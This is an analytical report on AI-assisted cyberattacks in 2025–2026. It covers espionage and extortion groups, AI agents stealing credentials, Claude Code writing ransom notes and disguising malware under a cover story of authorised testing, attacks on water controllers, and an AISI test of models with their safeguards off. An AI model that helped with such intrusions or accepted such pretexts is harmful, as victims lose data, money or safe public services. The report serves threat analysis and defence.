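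APT45's thousands of prompts are the best evidence in the May tracker of state-linked hackers using AI on a large scale. But Google does not connect the use of AI by APT45, UNC2814 or APT27 to a particular victim. These cases show what the groups were working on, but not whether any attack succeeded because of AI.

Other state-linked groups have had mixed results. One China-linked espionage group tried to design an agent that would observe a target, reason about it and act, but CyberInsider reports that the group only got as far as trying to build the framework. Google also found AI-written filler code in CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. The filler is meant to hide what the malware does, but the model had added comments that identified the code as unused, and the hackers left them in, presumably through carelessness.

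### Iran

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes the company's latest Iranian case, an influence operation that used fake journalists to plant articles. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

Iranian hackers have used chatbots for years. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a group called Storm-0817 had sought ChatGPT's help with malware to steal information from Android phones, according to SecurityWeek. More recently, APT42 used Gemini to write and debug malicious tools and to research ways of exploiting flaws. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* cites this finding from the February tracker by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which is well placed to know because Google runs Gemini.

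The evidence about MuddyWater, a group linked to Iranian intelligence, is less direct. Cybersecurity Dive, citing the security company Group-IB, reports that the group used AI to develop four malware variants for a January 2026 campaign. Palo Alto Networks' *Unmasking Boggy Serpens' AI-Powered Surge* also describes traces of AI-assisted development in the group's malware. Neither account shows which model the group used or how it got access.

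Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Cybersecurity Dive that AI had "compressed the distance between intent and action" for Iran but had not turned it into a fundamentally different cyber power. The known cases fit that view, since in each one AI helped Iranian groups with research, translation or programming they already did.

### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several clusters of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. Each cluster had its own tools, but Anthropic judged from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation.

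Most of the suspected affiliates' break-ins began with a stolen login or key. One suspected affiliate, a French speaker, scanned 1.8 million Android apps and ran a system that collected GitHub tokens. The app scans and the token collection supplied the credentials for most of this person's confirmed break-ins.

The operators then gave AI agents a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential gave access to. The agents explored the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised what they found and kept going until they finished. Anthropic says the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. People decided what to do with the data and made the extortion demands.

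In one case, attackers first took data belonging to about 200 customers of a business software provider. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

The stolen tokens all came from a single store of login sessions, so an attacker who reached it could copy them together. Their number is therefore a poor measure of the agents' ability. The attackers also may not have broken into all 40 companies, since they would have had to use the tokens before they expired. Better evidence of the agents' ability comes from another intrusion, in which the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

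The group stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. It also broke into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid a ransom. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted.

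The affiliates had Claude accounts, which Anthropic banned, but they also stole AI keys from their victims. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### A zero-day and a six-hour campaign

Google Threat Intelligence Group says that prominent criminal hackers were working together to use the two-factor zero-day against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. There are no known victims.

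The flaw existed because a programmer had written an exception into the login check. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, but this would not have been much of an obstacle, because criminals can buy stolen passwords in bulk. Google doesn't name the criminals or describe which parts of the work they used the AI model for.

SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, the criminal group that compromised LiteLLM, as responsible for the credential campaign that took less than six hours to plan, build and run. The AI agents worked from written instructions on how to manage scans, deal with errors and switch IP addresses, so they did not need constant human supervision. They ran in a victim's cloud account, which made their traffic appear to come from a legitimate business. CyberInsider reports that they took thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

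Google's researchers were impressed by how quickly and independently the agents combined hacking techniques, but saw nothing new in the techniques themselves. The six-hour figure probably excludes some of the work, since TeamPCP had to break into the cloud account before it could run anything there. Neither SecurityWeek nor CyberInsider names the chatbot or explains how TeamPCP got access to it.

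### How spies and criminals differ

The spies and the extortionists differed most clearly in what they took. GTG-20006 repeatedly sought information about Ukraine and military drones, and spent days studying a single product. The ShinyHunters affiliates usually went straight for customer databases, because almost any company will worry about a leak of its customers' data. An extortionist can tolerate many failed attempts if one victim pays, but a spy may gain nothing from many successful break-ins if none of the victims has the right information.

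North Korea's UNC1069 doesn't fit this division, because it steals cryptocurrency for a state. The Changsha students don't fit it either if they were partly looking for work.

The espionage groups were also more patient than the criminal ones. GTG-20006 used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens, and it blocked security updates on victims' computers so that they would not receive new malware signatures. APT27 was apparently building infrastructure for future attacks. The criminals were faster, and one theft at a software company took only hours from first access to bulk copying. But some ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and logins inside victims' systems so they could return after the victims reset the stolen ones.

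State-linked and criminal groups get their models in much the same way. Nearly all of these operations used hosted models, either under false pretences or with stolen keys, and none involved stolen weights. UNC2814 posed as a security expert, GTG-10007 used accounts from a country where Claude isn't sold, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used their victims' keys. Criminals seem readier to use stolen keys, probably because they find them while stealing other data.

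Developers could therefore have interrupted most of these operations by closing an account or cancelling a key, as Anthropic did in its cases. Attacks run on private copies of open-weight models would rarely appear in such reports.

### Whether sophistication still identifies an attacker

Anthropic says investigators can no longer treat an advanced attack as a sign that a government was behind it, because AI now does the work that used to require a large team. Its best evidence is a comparison between two of its own cases. GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist with a political grudge and stolen keys, had 42 targets, while GTG-20006, a Russian intelligence operation, had more than 20.

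A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose state-linked groups carry out 100 of every 1,000 intrusions, and 60 of those 100 look sophisticated. If 2% of the other 900 also look sophisticated, that adds 18. The chance that a sophisticated intrusion came from a state-linked group is then:

60 / (60 + 18) = 77%

Now suppose AI raises the share of sophisticated-looking intrusions among the other 900 from 2% to 20%, or 180 intrusions:

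60 / (60 + 180) = 25%

Sophistication would change from a fairly good clue that an intrusion is state-linked to a poor one. Even if AI also made all 100 state-linked intrusions look sophisticated, the chance that a sophisticated-looking intrusion was state-linked would rise only to 36%. But if the share of other attackers' intrusions that look sophisticated rose only from 2% to 4%, that chance would still be 63%. The strength of Anthropic's claim therefore depends on how many ordinary criminals can now carry out attacks that look advanced.

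Anthropic's cases cannot provide that number because they were hand-picked, and some users in the logs Cisco Talos studied were novices who got little from their models. The share has surely risen, since several of Anthropic's cases would have been very hard for one person a few years ago. It is much less clear whether it has risen enough to make sophistication useless.

AI seems to have narrowed the gap between criminal and state-linked groups most in speed and in the number of victims an attacker can handle. Some criminal groups are now ahead of some state-linked ones in those respects. TeamPCP had a working multi-agent system within hours, while the China-linked group in Google's September tracker never finished its framework. GTG-20006 still stands out for combining hotel networks, phone malware, email theft and days of technical study to pursue a few targets. An AI model can do much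 of that work, but the operation still needs someone who wants the result and will keep paying for it.

Anthropic partly accepts this. It says intent is now the main difference between state-linked and criminal groups, and it used GTG-20006's targets and working habits to connect the actor to Russia. In the example above, suppose half of the 60 sophisticated state-linked intrusions were aimed at military drone makers, compared with 1% of the 180 others. A sophisticated attack on a drone maker would then have about a 94% chance of being state-linked, even though sophistication alone is weak evidence of a state link.

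### What attribution depends on now

Investigators can't always tell from the targets whether a state-linked or criminal group is responsible, since criminals also steal from governments and spies also break into ordinary companies. They often depend on the attackers' mistakes. In a 2025 case, OpenAI connected a ChatGPT account to known Chinese groups partly because the email address used to register it had reportedly also sent phishing messages (OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025)). OpenAI (2025) also linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used in the attacks.

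Developers can also use their logs of an attacker's requests, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic, for example, could describe GTG-10007's separate projects, its target lists and the agents' standing instructions, while a victim would have seen only the part of the operation that reached its own network.

For investigators without those logs, AI weakens some traditional clues. Programmers' coding habits can help identify them, but code that a model writes may show few of its user's habits. Different attackers who download the same framework will leave similar traces, so shared tools are poor evidence that two attacks are connected. A model can also write comments in any language its user chooses, which makes the language of the comments a weaker clue to the user's identity.

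Attackers tried to mislead investigators long before they had AI. *Iran-sponsored threat group behind false flag social engineering campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes how MuddyWater spent months posing as Chaos, a criminal ransomware group, while it went after government bodies and other strategic targets. If a state-linked group can pass for criminals by borrowing a name and some methods, models that write convincing messages and code will probably make the disguise easier.

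An operation that Google disclosed in November shows how little evidence investigators may have. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It watched for security fixes in widely used software, used each fix to work out the original flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. Stolen data on one of the system's servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes no person took part at any stage of the intrusion, though someone had to build the system and give it API keys.

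This goes beyond what Google had seen by September, when it said it knew of no attackers using a fully autonomous process to find and exploit zero-days. But exploit_agent may not fit that description either because, by Otto's account, it started from published fixes and so attacked flaws that the software's makers already knew about.

Google called the attackers Russian-speaking but did not name a group or government. It based that description on Russian comments in the code, including a note to put API keys in a settings file rather than in a chat. The note sounds like an AI assistant's instructions to its user. If so, the user probably wrote to the model in Russian, but could also have asked for Russian comments to mislead anyone who found the code. The system used both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own hardware, so a developer that found the requests sent to its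 models would still see only part of the attack.

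## Attacks on infrastructure, finance and health care

Most of the operations described so far ended with stolen data, but attacks on infrastructure, finance and health care can also interrupt a water supply, empty an exchange's accounts or delay treatment. AI has probably contributed to some of these attacks, but its role in several of the most serious ones was small or is unknown.

### Infrastructure

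#### From the office network to the machines

A water company's office network handles email, bills and customer records, while its operational technology (OT) runs the physical plant. OT relies largely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. Energy, water and agricultural companies use PLCs to control pumps and monitor processes, as Greig (2026) explains in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. Power stations and railways depend on similar equipment.

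An attacker who has broken into the office network still has to find a connection to the operational technology (OT), get across it, work out what each controller does and decide what to change. AI agents are good at the early steps because most office networks run the same well-documented products. The later steps are harder to automate because every plant is set up differently. A number in a controller's memory might be a pump's speed at one plant and an alarm threshold at another, and an attacker may not be able to tell which from the controller alone.

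Agents also rely on trial and error. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's NCSC, argues that attackers' work suits automated tools because an exploit clearly either works or doesn't (Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That is true of getting into a controller, but less so of using it to cause physical damage. A new setting may take hours to affect a reservoir, the attacker may have no way to see the result, and a wrong guess can set off a safety system or alert the staff. An agent therefore gets fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

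Many plants are poorly defended. Operators keep machines for decades and can't easily stop them to install updates. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. During the Biden administration, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin (2026), *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*).

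#### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help examine the attack on one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

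The attacker used two commercial models. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and improved the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines of code and used only publicly known techniques. Claude also turned a basic program for controlling hacked machines into a professional one within two days.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial systems. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified the server's purpose and rated it an important target. After finding that a single password protected the server, Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked,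 and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the industrial systems any other way.

This evidence is unusually good because two companies that had developed neither model examined the attacker's files. AI probably helped most by identifying the industrial server. A data thief with no knowledge of water treatment might have passed over it, and Dragos says that mapping such a network by hand usually takes considerably longer than the few hours Claude took. The attack failed before the stage that is hardest to automate. Even with the right password, the attacker would still have had to learn how the plant worked before making controlled changes.

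Dragos says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and that current models give attackers no new ways to hack industrial systems. It also argues that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that companies should monitor activity inside their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and a password was enough to keep the attacker out in Monterrey. The advice may still be sound, because the attacker would have got in by guessing the password.

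#### Controllers that anyone can reach

An attacker can bypass the office network if a controller is connected directly to the internet. On 31 July 2026, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that hackers had attacked water systems in several US states. Some utilities took their systems offline and ran them by hand, and some told customers to boil their water. Sabin reports that officials issued the boil-water advisories as a precaution and that the hackers affected water pressure in some towns. CISA counted more than 100 systems targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

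On 9 December, NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) described research by Dragos. Dragos found that the hackers had compromised hundreds of water treatment facilities in the United States and thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. The victims also included oil, gas and manufacturing companies.

The attackers struck in two waves. They locked operators out of some systems and quietly altered machinery settings, using new malware that communicated directly with the devices. The quiet changes are more worrying than the lockouts because operators may go on trusting a machine whose settings have changed. Operators who are locked out know that something is wrong and can switch to manual control.

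Dragos judged that Iran-linked malware used against a water utility, apparently the malware from the July attacks, was simple and likely written with AI's help, according to Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026). Monitum OT, a news service for industrial sites, was summarising another outlet's story and gives none of Dragos' reasons, so the claim needs better support.

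If Dragos is right, AI-assisted malware has already interfered with a public service. But a competent programmer could have written such simple malware without AI, so AI would only have saved the attackers time. They could also use the malware only because the controllers were exposed to the internet.

##### The Siemens scripts

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The scripts looked like ordinary monitoring tools but could read and change a controller's memory and instructions. The attackers relied on known flaws, weak or default passwords and public information about the devices.

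The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They listed possible consequences such as damaged equipment and interference with emergency shutdown systems, but reported no case in which the scripts had caused either. They did not name the model or explain how they knew AI had written the scripts. Sabin reports that the device played a key role in the attacks on water systems, though the agencies did not make that connection in their warning.

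The agencies said AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial equipment. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, told Axios that attackers might previously have had to get hold of the device itself or study its technical manuals, and that a model can now do some of that work for them. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) supports this with a test in which Claude helped develop ways to attack controllers that water utilities use.

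##### Iran's suspected role

CBS News reported that the July cyberattacks on water systems had affected at least 12 states. Officials suspected Iran-backed hackers, but TechRadar called the attribution uncertain.

Whoever carried out those attacks, Iran-linked hackers have been preparing for this kind of work. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's research on a group that in 2023 was putting slogans on operators' screens. Over 18 months, the group assembled tools for several manufacturers' controllers. It now copies the files that describe how a plant's controllers are set up, rewrites the controllers' instructions and shows operators false readings. The copied files help the group work out what each number in a controller means.

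The group targeted American water utilities and the British energy sector. It did not need a zero-day vulnerability because it could reach the controllers over the internet. Disconnecting those controllers from the internet would stop this method whether or not the attackers had AI.

In August The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown, which did not affect the country's wider power supply. Mueller had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind both this attack and those on American water systems. The type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown, and Sabin mentions no evidence that the hackers used AI in the attack on the plant.

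#### Britain's two-year warning

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that Britain would probably face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. In its annual review, published the same day, the agency judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by then, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The headline of the agency's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, omits this uncertainty and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks" within two years.

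The main argument for the forecast is that organisations have left weaknesses in place for years and that AI will let attackers find and exploit them on a much larger scale. Horne blamed these weaknesses on decades of "tech on the cheap". Attackers still use familiar methods. In the review's figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began when attackers exploited an application open to the internet, used phishing, misused a valid account or came in through a remote service. AI agents have already helped with such methods in documented cases, so the argument doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough.

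These figures don't show how often attackers use AI now. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, but Constantin doesn't say how many attacks involved AI. In June Horne said that hostile states had launched 200 attacks on British infrastructure in five months, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). That count evidently includes many less serious attacks, since it is far higher than the full-year total of nationally significant ones.

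The review predicts that AI will improve existing techniques more than it will find new flaws, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). This prediction may be too cautious, because a week earlier governments and companies hurried to install security updates after researchers used AI to discover two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites use.

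The NCSC also thinks China is likely the best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on infrastructure and highly likely has the intent, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). But ransomware mostly comes from criminals who want money, whereas a state preparing for a conflict would have good reason to stay hidden, so China's abilities are weak support for a forecast about ransomware. They are more relevant to another prediction in the review, that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028.

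Horne pointed to the October cyberattacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets as a recent example of attacks on physical systems. The review also covers a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for that attack. ABC News mentions no use of AI in either case, so these examples also don't show what AI adds.

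AI-written ransomware already exists. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes people with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware, including a seller who offered it to other criminals as a service. It seems quite likely that a gang will use such a program against a small British utility, and one such attack would fulfil the NCSC's forecast. The forecast doesn't predict a long national blackout, though Horne did warn business leaders that they might have to explain why the "lights aren't on".

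### Finance

Financial companies are attractive targets because an attacker can steal money from them directly and move it within seconds. Banks can sometimes stop or recall a fraudulent payment, but cryptocurrency exchanges are more exposed because nobody can reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it.

#### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the exchange's internal AI tools, Futurism reported in November.

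Companies often let AI tools read internal files or act in their systems so that employees can request tasks in ordinary language. An attacker who takes control of the tool may be able to use those permissions without having their own AI model. As with a stolen API key, the activity can look like the victim's normal work.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI.

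North Korea's record supports this argument. The FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so the group could already carry out enormous thefts. It is harder to say whether the Binance theft would have succeeded without the hijacked tool. The tool may have been essential if it had permissions that the attackers couldn't get elsewhere, but it was a convenience if they could have used an employee's account instead. The size of the theft doesn't settle this, because it depends on how much money the attackers could reach. Binance also has an interest in presenting the attackers as patient and skilled.

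North Korea has used AI to earn salaries as well as to steal cryptocurrency, as the group UNC1069 does. Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, and their pay was meant to help fund the country's weapons programmes. Many of them could hardly have kept the jobs without AI, because they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages on their own. AI made a much larger difference in this scheme than it apparently did at Binance.

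#### Banks and regulators

There is less public evidence about banks. GTG-1002 and GTG-10007, the Chinese operations described earlier, both targeted banks, but Anthropic did not name any bank that either had broken into. The FBI lists financial services among the sectors that attackers have targeted with ARTEX, the free hacking framework (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The list does not show how many attacks succeeded.

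A stronger case is a 2025 extortion campaign by a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude, which extracted data from several victims, including a financial institution. The data included bank account details, but Anthropic does not report that the criminal moved money out of anyone's account. Making fraudulent payments is a different task from stealing a bank's records, because payments often need approval from more than one person and pass through separate fraud checks.

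Criminals can also steal from a bank's customers without hacking the bank. Anthropic found criminals using AI to analyse stolen data, steal credit card information and create false identities. These frauds cause many small losses and rarely threaten the financial system.

Martin includes the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, among the authorities concerned about frontier AI's effect on hacking. The Record's earlier story on the chair's warning presented cyber risk from frontier AI as the most immediate concern for global finance. Banks depend on many of the same software suppliers and payment networks, so one flaw could interrupt several banks at once. Customers who can't reach their money may then lose confidence in banks that are otherwise sound.

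This is still a forecast. The Binance theft was very large, but it affected one exchange and did not cause a failure across shared systems. Models' current ability to find flaws is a stronger reason for the regulators' concern than any attack on banks so far.

### Health care

Extortionists have unusual power over hospitals, which can't stop treating patients while they repair their computers. Hospital networks also include scanners, laboratory machines and other equipment that may run old software for many years. Hospitals hold medical histories too, which patients can't replace after a leak as they could a bank card.

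#### GTG-2002

Health care providers were among the victims of GTG-2002. Anthropic's August 2025 report says the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in the previous month, including government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions.

The attacker gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that used the familiar cover story of authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. Once inside a network, it identified important servers and collected logins. When security software detected a malicious program, Claude suggested ways to disguise it. Claude then sorted the stolen material, including medical records, patient information and social security numbers.

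Claude also helped run the extortion. It read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and it wrote ransom notes that mentioned each victim's exact finances, number of employees and industry regulations. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though some were higher, according to the report's summary. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to respond. Claude also drew up plans for other ways to make money, such as selling the data or extorting the people whose records it contained.

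An extortion group might previously have needed separate people to break in, sort the files and negotiate. Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI could have the impact of a team. The range of tasks makes this plausible, but Anthropic is the only source for the campaign. The instructions, reports and ransom notes it published are simulated examples, so readers can't check how much the attacker had to correct Claude's work.

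The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data but did not use traditional ransomware, which encrypts victims' systems. The known harm to patients is therefore the theft of their private information. Anthropic does not report that any treatment was interrupted or say whether any victim paid. It banned the accounts and began developing a classifier, a program that flags this type of activity.

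#### UNC6508 and medical research

In June 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an espionage campaign by UNC6508, a group it links to China. The campaign had gone on for several years and targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

SecurityWeek mentions the campaign in an article about attackers' use of AI, but does not say that UNC6508 used any. The campaign is good evidence that a China-linked group wants medical research, but it shouldn't count as an AI-assisted attack without further evidence. AI would be useful for sorting years of stolen laboratory data, as it was for the files GTG-20006 stole.

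#### Hospitals and harm to patients

There is little documentation of AI use in attacks on hospitals. The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX against health care and finance, and GTG-10007's targets included health companies. Neither account names a hospital or describes effects on patients. Hospitals may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI, and they have more urgent things to investigate during an emergency.

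There is better evidence that cyberattacks in general can kill patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) linked records of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. About 4 in 100 Medicare patients who were already in hospital when an attack began died there, compared with about 3 in 100 similar patients at other times. The paper estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

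All of these attacks happened before criminals had capable AI models, so none of the deaths can be blamed on AI. The study also concerns ransomware that disrupted hospitals' systems, whereas GTG-2002 only stole data. AI would endanger patients mainly by letting criminals carry out more of these disruptive attacks, or shut down more of each hospital before staff could respond. If AI doubled the number of such attacks and nothing else changed, deaths would roughly double.

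## How much AI adds to attackers' capability

Estimates of how much harm AI will add to cyberattacks depend on its uplift. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. It is hard to measure because nobody can see how the same attack would have gone without AI.

### What uplift is measured against

As a formula:

uplift = result with AI − result the same attacker would have had without it

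Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into 12 companies in a month. The uplift is three companies if the criminal could have broken into nine of them without it, and 12 if the criminal could not have broken into any. The logs would look much the same in both cases, since they record only what happened with AI.

The answer also depends on whether attackers are compared with having no AI at all or with having the AI they could otherwise get. A criminal who steals a frontier model could have downloaded an open-weight one instead. If the open-weight model would have been enough for ten of the 12 break-ins, the theft added only two, even if AI as a whole added all 12.

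The usual way to compare attackers with and without AI is a randomised trial, in which some volunteers attack a test network with AI and others without it. Nobody can run such a trial on real criminals, so investigators have to guess what an attacker could have done without AI, usually from a few clues about the person's skill.

The known cases are also a biased sample, which can make AI's contribution look larger or smaller than it is. Victims' reports leave out people who tried AI without success, and developers' logs don't cover attackers who run a model privately.

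Most of the reports on how much AI helps attackers come from organisations with an interest in the answer. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, relays a warning from researchers at Palo Alto Networks that security teams will have to reorganise to handle the workload. The company sells incident response, so it has good evidence of how busy its own staff are. But demand for that service could also rise because customers have become more nervous.

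### The Zero Energy test

Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems because the testers control the conditions. The most striking recent result comes from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built. It imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but left none in this one.

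Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

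The five hours in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) was the time of the model's fastest run, which cost about $50. The model solved the network 12 times out of 12, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting the same result.

The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, testing those hypotheses with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI found this particularly striking and had not seen it in its networks before. It is the best evidence so far that AI can make attacks more sophisticated as well as faster.

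The models have also improved quickly. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

#### What made the test easier

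AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. A security team would have had about 15 hours to detect an attack moving at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace.

Real organisations do not always detect intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a test in which human experts working for CISA gained control across the networks of two infrastructure organisations. Only one detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often intrusions go undetected, but the test shows that skilled people could already carry out this kind of attack.

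A misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold than that they can gain one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

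Zorz lists other simplifications. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates issued since the beginning of September. The network was small and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users. Some of these conditions may have made the attack harder, since an attacker targeting a real company could have tricked an employee or found a forgotten server. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve it.

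#### Ability without a human comparison

Some reporters contrasted the model's five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A fair comparison would need the time and cost for skilled people to attack the same network. On Zero Energy, AISI also measured only the models' ability, not how much they would help a human attacker. Still, $168 would pay for perhaps an hour of a professional tester's time, so the saving is probably very large.

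Some research does compare AI with people on the narrower task of finding flaws. Geller (2026) reports one such comparison, for internet-connected devices, in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes no comparison with people, but it describes tests of the model on real software. The model found a flaw in a server program that would let an attacker run commands on the machine, and the flaw was still in the latest release. It also built a working attack on a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled one of the browser's main protections, so this attack alone would not normally take over the whole browser.

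#### Why the result matters most for stolen or stripped models

Ordinary customers don't get the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards also apply to requests made with a stolen API key, so AISI's result overstates what such a key would give an attacker. The result is a much better guide to what an attacker could do after stealing the weights and removing the refusals, or after breaking into an evaluator that runs the model with its safeguards off.

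Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers approved security professionals a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 through its Daybreak programme, though it still monitors their use. A stolen Daybreak login would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, because it would give access to a model more permissive than the public version but less permissive than the one AISI tested.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", the top level of its own cybersecurity scale. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI's result supports the rating.

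### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of field data comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

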